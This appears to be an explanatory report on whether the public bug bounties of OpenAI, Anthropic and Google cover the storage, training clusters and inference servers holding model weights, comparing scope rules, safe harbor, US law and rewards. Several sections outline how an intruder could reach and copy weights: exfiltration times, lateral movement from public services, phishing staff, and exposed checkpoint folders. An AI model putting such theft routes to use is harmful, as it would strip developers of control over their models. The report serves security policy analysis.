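# Whether the Public Bug Bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cover the Systems That Hold Model Weights

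## What model weights are, where they sit, and what a bug bounty is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run at least one bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them under published rules. The three companies also hold some of the most valuable files in the AI industry, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement. So it matters whether the bounties cover the systems that store and run the weights, and whether any of the companies has ever asked the public to try to break into those systems.

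As of December 2026, no such public invitation is known. The companies pay outsiders to test websites, apps and APIs (the interfaces through which other software calls a model), along with the servers behind them. A few of their offers come close to covering the weights. Google's bounty for AI products lists model theft among the flaws it covers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, though the targets are products such as Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose its proprietary information, a category broad enough to include weights, though it does not name them. Google Cloud comes closest. It will consider its top reward of $250,000 for someone who gets code running inside Borg, Google's production infrastructure, according to Sugue's (2026) *Google Cloud raises top bug bounty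 to USD $250,000*, but that person must then stop at once.

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 7, 2026 leaves unclear whether the program covers systems that hold weights. Anthropic describes the program as a search for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code", and a server that stores weights is infrastructure on any normal reading. But the policy does not mention weights, training clusters or inference servers, and Anthropic forbids testers to download or keep any data they find.

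### What weights are

A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program that does this is fairly short, and much of its design is public. Most of the differences between developers' models are in the weights, which are the product of months of computing and of later rounds of training that made the model useful and taught it to refuse certain requests.

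The files are large, but a thief could still move them. Their size is the number of weights times the bytes each weight takes up. The three companies do not publish these counts for their best models, but a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries that much in about 27 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to run models more cheaply with some loss of quality, cuts the time to under seven minutes. If a defender limits the machines that hold the weights to sending out 10 megabits per second, the two-terabyte copy takes more than 18 days, which gives someone a chance to notice.

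Developers have no remedy for stolen model weights comparable to patching flawed code, resetting a stolen password or revoking a leaked key. Because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, nothing goes missing that would reveal the theft. The copy is exact, and the developer cannot switch it off, update it or see how it is used. It also runs without the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters on incoming requests and the power to close an abusive account. The copy does keep the refusals trained into the weights, but further training can remove these with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one, but the copy keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

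### Where the copies are

No outsider knows everywhere these companies keep their weights, but the main locations follow from how developers build and serve large models.

A model first exists in a training cluster, a group of thousands of specialized chips whose memory holds the current weights while training runs. Failures are common at that scale, so the training software regularly saves its state to storage as a checkpoint. A checkpoint contains the weights and usually some extra numbers needed to resume training, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Storage therefore accumulates versions of the model, many of them close to finished. Researchers need access to these checkpoints to evaluate, compare and further train them. An attacker who takes over any account with that access, or any automated job that runs under one, could reach the files.

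The finished model then goes to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. A large model takes up several chips, and the company runs many such groups of chips to meet demand, so a popular model exists in many complete copies. These servers also constantly process text from strangers. Encryption can protect the weights on disk and in transit, but the chips have to compute with the unencrypted numbers, so the weights are readable somewhere in the hardware.

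Many of these machines belong to other firms. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's, so these partners do part of the work of guarding the weights. *Security on the Path to AGI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes work with partners on the company's Stargate data center project and lists access controls, cryptographic protections and hardware-backed security among the measures. Google largely runs its models in its own data centers, so it relies less on other firms. Ownership matters for bounties because a company can authorize tests only of its own systems. In the February 2025 version of its general bounty rules, Google says it cannot authorize tests of systems that its vendors or partners operate, even under a Google brand.

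"Weight systems" here means the storage, the training clusters, the inference servers and the access controls that determine which people and programs may read the weight files.

### Two ways toward the weights

An intruder with no inside help can start from a public product, such as a web application or an API, where a flaw sometimes lets them run commands on the server behind it. That server probably holds no weights, so the intruder searches it for passwords and keys, looks for nearby machines that accept logins or commands from it, and moves from machine to machine until they reach one with permission to read the weights. Each move requires another weakness, and a well-built network has few.

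The first stage of the route has happened in practice. In brutecat's *StubZero*, a security researcher describes how an automated tool flagged a Google Cloud API with debugging functions open to the public. The researcher used information leaking from them to run code in Google Cloud's production environment, and got in again three months later. Google paid $148,337 in all. VPNCentral's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability* attributes $75,000 of that to the second break-in, which Google judged the more serious. The case is evidence only about the first stage, and does not show how far that production environment was from any model's weights.

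The other way in is through corporate systems, meaning the mail, chat, sales and personnel software the company runs on. The attacker tricks an employee into giving up a login, or exploits a flaw in an outside supplier's software, and then searches messages and documents for credentials to something more valuable. A researcher's account with permission to load checkpoints would be an obvious target. OpenAI disclosed in March 2025 that it had dealt with a campaign of spear phishing (deceptive messages written for particular people) against its employees.

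The companies' bounties cover the start of the first route fairly well but hardly cover most of the second. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* asks researchers not to phish employees or sneak into offices. Anthropic excludes social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), physical intrusion and anything that involves an insider. OpenAI's 2023 rules excluded social engineering and attacks with stolen or leaked credentials, as TechTarget reported. They did allow some research on the software side, since TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* lists "third-party corporate targets" among the categories that qualified. The bans are reasonable, because no company wants thousands of strangers tricking its staff. But a real thief would ignore them, so the bounties leave the defenses against these methods untested.

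### From report to payment

A bug bounty has a page of rules that names the systems researchers may test, lists the flaws that do not count, and limits the methods they may use. The rules usually include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow them. OpenAI (2023) chose an outside platform, Bugcrowd, to handle reports. Anthropic uses another, HackerOne, and Google takes reports through its own site.

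The researcher sets up test accounts and looks for flaws. Anthropic requires a HackerOne email address for those accounts and a header with the researcher's HackerOne name on each request, which helps distinguish testers from attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw demonstrates it with as little intrusion as possible and writes a report with steps for reproducing it. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, judging its severity and checking whether anyone reported it earlier, because only the first report earns money. Anthropic commits to acknowledging a submission within three business days and doesn't pay for a flaw it cannot reproduce from the report.

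Google publishes the most detail on how it sets rewards. The base amount depends on the kind of flaw and the sensitivity of the product. An exceptional report, which includes a root cause analysis and a proposed fix, earns 1.5 times the base, and a poor one earns half. In Google's example, running code on a server for accounts.google.com has a base of $101,010, which an exceptional report raises to $151,515. Google also lowers the reward by a step if, for example, the attack needs a lot of help from the victim, so $5,000 becomes $3,133.70. A panel sets the final amount at its discretion.

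In its rules, Google tells researchers to report a potential problem as soon as they discover it, and says that its panel will consider the maximum impact even if the reporter could not explore it. But it also says in the same rules that it judges the impact actually reported and disregards potential impact. Someone who found the first step of a path toward the weights, and properly stopped there, would have to hope that the panel would consider the maximum impact.

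A company may restrict what researchers publish even after paying them a bounty. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose their findings until it confirms in writing that they may. According to TechTarget, OpenAI's 2023 rules forbade public disclosure altogether.

In 2026, bug bounty programs are straining to triage reports. Sugue quotes Michael Cote, who leads the Google Cloud program, as saying that valid reports had held steady over 18 months while the total had "grown tremendously", because automated tools make reports easy to produce. Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source software bounty, at least for a time, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

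### Arrangements that resemble a bounty

A vulnerability disclosure program gives researchers a way to report security flaws and promises them fair treatment, but usually doesn't pay them. Anthropic ran one for its internet-facing systems until May 7, 2026, when it closed the program to new reports and directed researchers to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

Private programs pay only researchers whom the company has invited or accepted. OpenAI runs one on biological risks that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, an input that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of test questions. Anthropic earlier offered up to $15,000 for similar findings in an invite-only program with HackerOne. Both programs concern what a model can be made to write, not who can copy it. A company could also run a private bounty on the systems that hold its weights without telling the public,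 so one cannot be ruled out from the published rules.

A commissioned red team is hired to attack a company's systems as a real intruder would. Its contract can allow methods that a public bounty forbids, and the company knows who the testers are. OpenAI has named the security firm SpecterOps as its partner for continuous simulated attacks across its "corporate, cloud and production environments", a much wider range of systems than it lets the public test.

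### The programs and their top rewards

Google divides its bounties by product and advises researchers who are unsure where a flaw belongs to send it to the general program, which dates from 2010. *Introducing Google Cloud's new Vulnerability Reward Program* (Cote and Tulasiram, 2024) announced a separate bounty for Google Cloud in October 2024, with a top award of $101,010. The $250,000 tier followed two years later, and *Взломайте Google без чужих паролей — получите $250 000* (Antipov, 2026) reported it on October 31, 2026. OpenAI raised the maximum award in its security bounty fivefold in March 2025. DIGIT, a technology news site, still listed the same maximum a year later, when OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse problems. The second bounty's maximum is far lower, at $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

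| Program | Host | Start | Top reward | Source and date for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | April 11, 2023 | $100,000 ($20,000 until March 2025) | DIGIT, March 2026 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Bugcrowd | March 25, 2026 | $7,500 | SecurityWeek, March 2026 |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | HackerOne | Public policy dated May 7, 2026 | No maximum in the policy text | Anthropic, May 2026 |
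| Google and Alphabet VRP | Google | November 2010 | $101,010, or $151,515 for an exceptional report | Google, February 2025 |
| Google Cloud VRP | Google | October 18, 2024 | $250,000 ($101,010 at launch) | Sugue, November 2026 |
| Google AI VRP | Google | October 2025 | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Infosecurity Magazine, October 2025 |

The largest rewards go mostly to flaws that would hurt users and customers. Google Cloud pays $250,000 for taking full administrative control of any customer's project without prior access. The AI program pays $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, SecurityWeek reported. Under the 2025 versions of both Google's general rules and its Cloud rules, a flaw generally qualifies if it substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data. A bug that let an outsider run code on a Google server would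 very likely qualify whatever the server held, but one that exposed only a weight file would not clearly meet that test, because weights are not user data.

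## What it means for a system to be in scope

Researchers use the word "scope" for everything that a bounty's rules admit. In practice it covers four separate questions:

- May a researcher test this target?
- Does this kind of flaw count?
- Is this method allowed?
- Will the company pay for the report?

Whether a bug bounty covers a system, whether it accepts a type of flaw, and whether it pays for a report are separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. With model weights, it is especially easy to mistake an answer about flaws or payment for an answer about which systems are covered.

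### Four questions in one word

A system can be open to testing even if a particular kind of flaw in it is not eligible for a reward. Anthropic invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in its products, but its bounty does not reward getting a model to write forbidden instructions. Anthropic asks for such findings by email instead. Conversely, Google's (2023) guidance on AI bugs counted the theft of a confidential model's exact weights as an eligible flaw, but that did not establish which servers outsiders could attack to get them.

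The rules on methods are also separate from the rules on which flaws are eligible. A bug that lets one user read another's private data is a standard example of an eligible flaw on Google's websites. But in the February 2025 version of its general rules, Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts, so a researcher may demonstrate the bug between two test accounts but not on a stranger's account.

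Scope does not always determine payment. Google no longer pays anyone located in Russia, and it usually pays nothing for flaws in a company it bought less than six months ago. Yet it pays a standard $500 for security problems that are not technical vulnerabilities, such as an employee accidentally making a confidential document public.

A company may also fix a flaw and pay the person who reported it without the public learning of it. CVE identifiers are the standard public labels for known software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI (2025) assigns them mainly to flaws in software it distributes. It generally doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers or to misconfigurations. Weights sit on servers, so the public CVE list is a poor place to look for signs that an outsider has found a way to reach them.

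### Invited, reportable and forbidden

For any one program on any one date, a system can hold one of three positions.

A system is **invited** if the company lists it as a target, by name or by a description that clearly fits. Google's general rules of February 2025 invite nearly everything under google.com, youtube.com and deepmind.com, the domain of its AI laboratory. They also invite, in principle, any Google-owned web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. This description includes many systems that Google never names, but not a storage cluster full of checkpoints, because that isn't a web service.

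A system is **reportable** if the company has not listed it but will accept reports of flaws that people find in it by chance. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, as updated on November 20, 2025, invites people to report flaws they discover "in our systems", with no limit on which ones. It refers them to the bounty page for the rules on testing, so the policy itself does not give permission to test. Google's general rules also accept reports about software that other firms run, though outsiders may not test it. Google pays $100 to $500 for a report that it has misconfigured such software.

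A system is **forbidden** if the company excludes it by name or bans every practical method of reaching it. Google's Cloud bounty excludes the applications that customers host on its cloud, because only the customer can authorize testing them. Bans on methods probably matter more for weights. Anthropic bans entering buildings and deceiving employees, so a server that an outsider could reach only in those ways is off limits even if its rules don't name it.

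These positions can change abruptly. The disclosure program that Anthropic closed in May 2026 covered any internet-facing system that the company owned, operated or controlled, and it listed misconfigurations among the eligible flaws. A weight server mistakenly left open to the internet would therefore have been in scope, though the policy never mentioned weights. The bounty policy that replaced it has no equivalent sentence, but such a server would probably still be reportable because the bounty now takes all the reports.

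### Why silence is not an invitation

Bug bounty rules permit testing only on the systems they include. OpenAI's 2023 rules authorized testing within the policy's scope and told researchers to test only systems in scope, according to Programmer DD's summary in *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, tells companies that adopting one of its safe harbor statements does not widen their scope, which still depends on the assets they explicitly include.

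There are practical reasons to limit testing to listed targets. A company that lists a target has presumably considered what happens when strangers probe it. It may not have done so for a training cluster, where a careless test could interrupt an expensive run and staff could not tell a tester from a thief. Anthropic accepts the same restriction in its published principles for finding flaws in other companies' closed-source software, which apply only where it has obtained authorization.

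A bounty program can name a target without making clear which systems the name covers. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, TechRadar's list of the target categories included "OpenAI Research Org". That name might refer to the clusters where OpenAI trains its models, or to a few websites. Without a description of the machines, a tester cannot treat the name as permission to attack a cluster.

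When the scope is unclear, it makes sense to ask the company. Anthropic gives an email address for questions about whether a piece of research fits its policy. In June 2026, OpenAI said on a help page that its disclosure policy explains how to request authorization for testing, but the policy contains no such instructions, only a link to the bounty page.

### What safe harbor promises

A researcher who stays in scope still has to trust the company not to sue, and the three companies give quite different assurances about this.

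In its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic explicitly promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its rules, and it presumes good faith from people who keep to its guidelines. But the promise applies only to researchers who have made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", and it is subject to Anthropic's own legal obligations. Researchers must also comply with all applicable laws. This condition is slightly circular, because legality under US law depends on whether the owner authorized the access, and the policy never calls the research authorized. A court might well infer authorization from the invitation to test, but researchers have to rely on that inference.

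OpenAI's disclosure policy contains no safe harbor. In it, OpenAI praises "hackers acting in good faith" but leaves the terms to the bounty page. The bounty rules did offer safe harbor when the program opened. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI would deny it to anyone who used extortion or threats, which implies that others would have it. Someone who reads only the disclosure policy and reports a flaw in an unlisted system has therefore been invited to report it but not promised protection from legal action.

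Google's general rules of February 2025 have no safe harbor clause either. Google reminds researchers that their testing "must not violate any law" and reserves the right to cancel the program at any time. The rules imply permission to test, since Google names the systems it cannot authorize people to test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), which compared seven AI companies, also recorded no safe harbor for Google and partial ones for OpenAI and Anthropic.

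Longpre and colleagues object most to a company being the sole judge of good faith, and they quoted Anthropic's wording as an example. Anthropic's policy still contained the same phrase two years later. HackerOne's "Gold Standard" safe harbor likewise says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterward. HackerOne's records from May 7, 2026 list Anthropic's old disclosure program as covered by the Gold Standard, even though the program's text reserved "final and sole discretion" to Anthropic. The Gold Standard field is empty for the current bounty, which could mean that Anthropic did not adopt the standard or only that nobody filled in the field.

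The company's position has some merit. Someone has to decide whether a stranger who copied data was a researcher or a blackmailer, and the company usually has the server logs. A company that sued people who had followed its rules would also soon stop receiving reports. Still, the researcher has to rely on the company's self-interest, and the company would be most tempted to read the rules strictly when the data was a model worth billions of dollars.

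Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses clearer wording. It promises not to sue, under any law or its own terms of service, over research done through its bounty, and says it considers that research authorized under the federal anti-hacking statute. Longpre and colleagues propose similar language, with a commitment to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues.

Wording of this kind does not bind prosecutors or other companies, such as the cloud provider whose machines the researcher accessed. A promise not to sue also does not protect a researcher's account from suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Google advises testers to create a separate account because it may not restore one that it disables.

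### Permission under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime, under various conditions, to access a computer "without authorization" or to go beyond the access one has, and it lets the owner sue. Running the same commands on the same server can therefore be paid work or a federal offense, depending on what the owner has allowed.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for federal prosecutors, defines such research as access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, done in a way that avoids harm, with the findings used primarily to make that class of device or service safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. The department also declines to bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of service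 of a website open to the public. But if the owner tells a person unambiguously in writing to stop, the department treats further access as unauthorized.

The manual section was unchanged in May 2026 and still dated May 2022. The department has archived its original press release, but that does not repeal the policy.

This protection is limited. The department says its policy creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court, and it could withdraw the policy without Congress. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, notes that the policy does not affect civil suits under the act. It also does not bind state prosecutors or other countries. Prosecutors must also weigh how sensitive the information is and any national security concerns. Both would count heavily against someone who was caught inside a system that holds model weights and whose good faith was in doubt.

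### A hard case: the exposed folder

Suppose a researcher follows a link in some public code to a cloud storage folder that anyone can read, perhaps because someone set its permissions wrongly. The folder contains a dozen files of about 50 gigabytes each, whose names include "checkpoint" and what looks like a developer's project name. The files may be a confidential model or a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone may download anyway, or they may belong to a customer or a hobbyist.

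None of the three companies lists such a folder as a target, so it isn't invited. But the folder is reportable, because the researcher did not go looking for it and all three companies have some channel that would take the report. Running a program that guesses thousands of folder names to find another would be testing, which needs permission.

Whether the flaw counts depends on the company. Anthropic's old program would have accepted it as a misconfiguration if Anthropic controlled the folder, but the program excluded systems that a service provider owned or operated. A folder that Anthropic configures on Amazon's machines arguably meets both conditions. According to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023), OpenAI's 2023 program promised credit for a unique report that led to "a code or configuration change". Closing the folder would be a configuration change.

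An honest researcher could break Anthropic's rules by downloading one of the files, which is the obvious way to confirm that they hold weights. The policy allows for inadvertent access, but the researcher must report it. OpenAI's 2023 rules required anyone who came across confidential data to stop, report it and delete any copies, according to Programmer DD. The researcher doesn't need to open even the first few kilobytes of a file, which in some common formats list the model's layers. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, but the folder's address should be enough here, since its staff can open the link and see the same list of files.

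The reward could be small. Google's closest precedent is a $500 reward for reporting a confidential document that an employee had shared by accident. If the panel decided instead that a logic flaw had leaked the data, the 2025 table would allow $500 to $13,337, depending on the product. The table does not tie the amount to the value of a stolen model.

The researcher who reads the list of files and reports it is in a fairly strong legal position. No password or other barrier blocked access, and under the Justice Department's policy prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Downloading all 600 gigabytes would badly weaken that position. The file names would suggest that the researcher knew what the files were, and the copying would be hard to describe as designed to avoid harm.

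## Web applications, APIs and user accounts

The three companies' public bug bounties almost entirely cover software that outsiders already use, which is probably where a thief with no inside help would start. The reward tables are a fair guide to what kinds of damage each company worries about most.

### Google's domains and tiers

Google's general rules of February 2025 allow testing of virtually all the content on six domains: google.com, youtube.com, blogger.com, deepmind.com, waymo.com (self-driving cars) and wing.com (delivery drones). They also allow testing of the apps that Google and Waymo publish in Apple's App Store. Android, Chrome and several other products have their own rules.

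This Google program lists deepmind.com but covers only technical flaws in browser extensions, mobile apps and web applications, so the listing does not bring Google DeepMind's training clusters into scope.

Google sorts targets into five tiers by how much harm a flaw could do. Tier 0 covers domains where a critical flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account or run code on the user's device. It also covers flaws with "global impact", such as one in the Google Analytics script that many other websites load. Tier 1 covers targets where a flaw could disclose particularly sensitive user data. Most of google.com and youtube.com belongs to tier 2, for normal applications, and the last two tiers contain acquired companies and low-priority sites. Google doesn't list deepmind.com as an example for any tier.

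Within a tier, the reward depends on what the attacker gains. Running code on a server earns $101,010 in the top two tiers and $75,000 on a normal application. Unrestricted access to a server's files or database earns $75,000 and $50,000 respectively. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, earns at most $20,000.

Of these flaws, unrestricted file access is closest to how someone might steal weights through a website, because anyone who could read every file on a server could read any weights stored there. But Google sets the reward by the sensitivity of the web application and has no higher rate for servers with valuable files. For flaws in a program's logic, it pays more when the leaked data is personal. In tier 0, a leak of highly sensitive personal information earns $50,000, while a leak of "other data", which would presumably include weights,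 earns $13,337.

Google usually pays nothing for many minor problems, including links on a Google site that redirect visitors elsewhere, tricks that log a user out, servers that reveal their software version, and flaws that affect only outdated browsers. It also often rejects reports of leaked API keys (the secret strings that identify a customer's software to an API) unless the researcher can describe a realistic attack.

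### Google's Cloud and AI programs

The Cloud program covers the computing services that Google rents to other organizations. Under the March 2025 rules, any Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data is eligible, but flaws in Workspace, Google's office software, go to the general program. The Cloud program again uses five product tiers. It pays the most for attacks that need neither the victim's cooperation nor existing access to the victim's project.

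Google Cloud's bug bounty program pays the most for a breach of its production environment. A researcher could show one by running code outside its sandbox (the restricted space meant to contain it), by sending arbitrary commands to production machines, or by bypassing all the permission checks. In March 2025 such a breach earned $50,000 to $101,010 on most products, and Google has since raised the program's maximum to $250,000. Google pays less for flaws that expose one customer's data to another. On the most important products, these earned up to $50,000 if the attacker could change the data and $25,000 if the attacker could only read it.

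That difference makes sense for most customers, since an attacker who can alter a company's records can usually do more harm than one who can only read them, but read access is enough to steal model weights.

This part of the Cloud program could also matter to Anthropic. Google sells access to Anthropic's models, so it probably stores copies of some of them in its cloud. A flaw that broke the separation between customers might expose those copies, and Google pays people to look for such flaws.

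The AI program is the newest of the three. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google handled the flaws it covers in its program for product abuse until October 2025, when it created the separate program to make the scope and rewards clearer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the program covers a flaw only if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. An ordinary login bug on the Gemini website would therefore belong to the general program.

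Google's AI program sorts products into flagship, standard and other tiers. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace among the flagships, and places AI Studio (a site where developers build on Gemini), the coding agent Jules and less central Workspace applications in a lower tier. The "other" tier covers most remaining uses of AI in Google products. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier. The tiers seem to follow how many people use a product. AI Studio ranks below Search, although it gives developers more direct access to the models.

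A researcher who reports a flaw to the wrong Google program loses little, because Google passes the report to whichever panel would pay the most. Google announced a pause in its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026, and the pause will last until 2027, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The open-source program still accepts supply-chain reports, which cover ways to tamper with software before it reaches its users. The Cloud and AI programs already handled flaws in open-source projects closely tied to their products, so the pause probably makes little difference to the systems around Gemini.

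### OpenAI's target groups

The most detailed published descriptions of the targets in OpenAI's security bounty date from April 2023, when the program opened. OpenAI has changed its products a great deal since then, so the current list on Bugcrowd must differ.

In 2023 the main target of OpenAI's bug bounty was ChatGPT, including logins, subscriptions, and plugins written by OpenAI or by the researchers themselves. Plugins by other developers were out of scope, according to Paganini's *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* (2023). The API was another target group, and GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program* also lists the subdomains of OpenAI's website.

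OpenAI's bug bounty program put exposed API keys in a separate group. Anyone who finds a customer's key, perhaps in public code, can run OpenAI's models at that customer's expense. OpenAI accepted reports of exposed keys but excluded attacks that used stolen or leaked credentials, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. A researcher could therefore report a key but not use it to test what it gave access to. A customer's key only lets its holder send requests to a model and receive the answers, so it gives no access to weights.

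None of the published accounts of the program describes what is in "OpenAI Research Org", the group whose name might cover training clusters. An outsider can reach or find everything else on the list online, so the group seems more likely to consist of research websites and accounts. TechRadar notes that each group had its own reward scale and that the maximum in some groups was below $20,000.

The kinds of flaw that OpenAI accepted reveal a little more. GBHackers lists familiar website bugs alongside three that bear on the servers behind the site:

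- Server-side request forgery makes a company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Internal machines often trust that server, so this is a common first step into a private network.
- A Cloudflare bypass lets an attacker send traffic straight to OpenAI's servers, around the outside service that filters it.
- "Running queries on private models" means getting answers from a model that OpenAI has not released to the public.

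Unauthorized access to a private model would be a serious leak, and no published account of OpenAI's targets includes anything closer to the models themselves. But the weights would stay on the server. The flaw would be in the software that decides which accounts may use which models, which may be quite separate from the controls on the weight files.

OpenAI's bug bounty paid according to severity in 2023. Rewards ranged from $200 to $500 at the lowest of four levels to $2,000 to $6,500 at the highest, with up to $20,000 for exceptional findings. It excluded password guessing, clickjacking (tricking someone into clicking a hidden button), error messages with no proven exploit, and fuzzing (feeding software random input to see what breaks).

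In March 2025 OpenAI described its bug bounty as covering its "infrastructure and products". Taken literally, "infrastructure" would include the systems that hold model weights, but the phrase came from an announcement, and researchers still had to follow the program's target list. The newer safety bounty names more recent products, which SecurityWeek lists as the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex, Operator and Connectors. All of these can act for a user or read the user's data. One OpenAI team triages reports for both programs and may move a report from one to the other, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

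### Anthropic's core and non-core targets

Anthropic divides its targets into core and non-core, presumably with lower rewards for non-core targets. In the policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic refers to "in-scope repos" and to assets "otherwise defined as core", so it must keep a list of targets. The policy text does not include that list, and the only product it names is Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a developer's own computer.

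Anthropic's policy treats a product released as a beta or research preview as non-core for its first month. New software tends to have the most bugs, and a researcher who finds one in the first week has some reason to delay reporting it until the month ends, though someone else may report it first. The policy also treats flaws in GitHub Actions, the automated jobs that run when someone changes the code in a repository, as non-core unless the researcher can show an effect on a core asset. These jobs often hold passwords and keys for other systems, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one could go on to attack those systems.

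Anthropic's exclusions are mostly routine, such as missing security settings on cookies and attacks that overload a server, but two are less routine. The first is "account takeovers", which, read literally, would exclude the kind of flaw that puts a Google domain in tier 0. Anthropic adds a note about brute-force attacks on other people's accounts, so it may only mean that researchers should not attack real users' accounts. The second is dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an outside software package that a company's code loads automatically. This could put the attacker's code on machines deep inside the company without touching its public websites. Google, by contrast, kept accepting supply-chain reports even when it suspended the rest of its open-source bounty.

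Anthropic says in the policy that it is working on a broad fix for flaws that get around Claude Code's permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a command before it runs. It expects to close many new reports of this kind as duplicates, which suggests that researchers have been finding such flaws. These flaws endanger the developer who runs Claude Code, and nothing in the policy connects them to Anthropic's own servers.

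| Program | Main public targets | How the company ranks them | Best-paid flaws | Examples of excluded flaws or targets | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Alphabet VRP | Web services on google.com, youtube.com, blogger.com, deepmind.com, waymo.com and wing.com; some apps | Five tiers, by possible harm to users | Running code on a Google server | Forced logouts, redirects, version numbers | Google, February 2025 |
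| Google Cloud VRP | Google Cloud products and web services | Five product tiers | Breach of the production environment | Customers' applications | Google, March 2025 |
| Google AI VRP | Search, Gemini apps, Workspace, AI Studio, Jules | Flagship, standard and other | Changing a victim's account or data | Flaws that do not depend on interaction with a generative model | SecurityWeek, October 2025 |
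| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | ChatGPT, the API, exposed API keys, "Research Org" | A reward scale for each group | Critical flaws, of no single type | Password guessing, clickjacking, fuzzing | TechRadar and GBHackers, April 2023 |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Claude Code; no full list in the policy text | Core and non-core | Not in the policy text | Overload attacks, dependency hijacking, cookie settings | Anthropic, May 2026 |

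### What the programs have produced

Google's bounties are by far the largest. In 2025 Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers, up from $11.8 million the year before, bringing the total since 2010 to $81.6 million, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The number of researchers rose by only 13%, so the average payment per researcher rose from about $18,000 to about $23,000. Google Cloud accounted for $3.57 million of the 2025 total and Chrome for $3.7 million.

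Google pays some of its bounties at invitation-only live hacking events. An event on AI products in Tokyo in April 2025 brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google. One on Google Cloud in June brought in 130 reports and paid $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 a report, roughly twice the Tokyo average. If Google counts that sum in the Cloud program's total for the year, the event accounted for about 45% of it. Invited specialists evidently still find serious flaws in a platform that Google has spent many years securing.

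The number of reports to OpenAI's program has grown quickly. The program had recorded 14 vulnerabilities within days of opening in April 2023, according to GBHackers, and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. DIGIT reported that the count was 417 a year later, so the third year produced about as many as the first two together.

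The rewards are small, however. DIGIT gives an average of $590.95 for the three months before late March 2026, a year after OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000. It is very unlikely that anyone earned that maximum in those months. If the 2023 minimum of $200 still applied, an average that low would have required more than 250 minimum payments for a single $100,000 reward, and OpenAI rewarded only about 208 reports in the whole year. If the average held for the program's entire life, OpenAI would have paid about $250,000 in three years, but a few large rewards in other months could make the true figure much higher.

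A low average payout could mean that OpenAI's public products have few serious flaws left, or that the people best able to find them work elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, gave a reason to suspect the second. When the program opened, she told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse to give up their right to publish in exchange for pay that isn't guaranteed. The results of Google's Cloud event also suggest that having skilled researchers look for flaws makes a large difference, though Google's averages are also raised by its higher pay for comparable flaws.

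Anthropic's policy gives no figures for reports or payments.

### Serious flaws that became public

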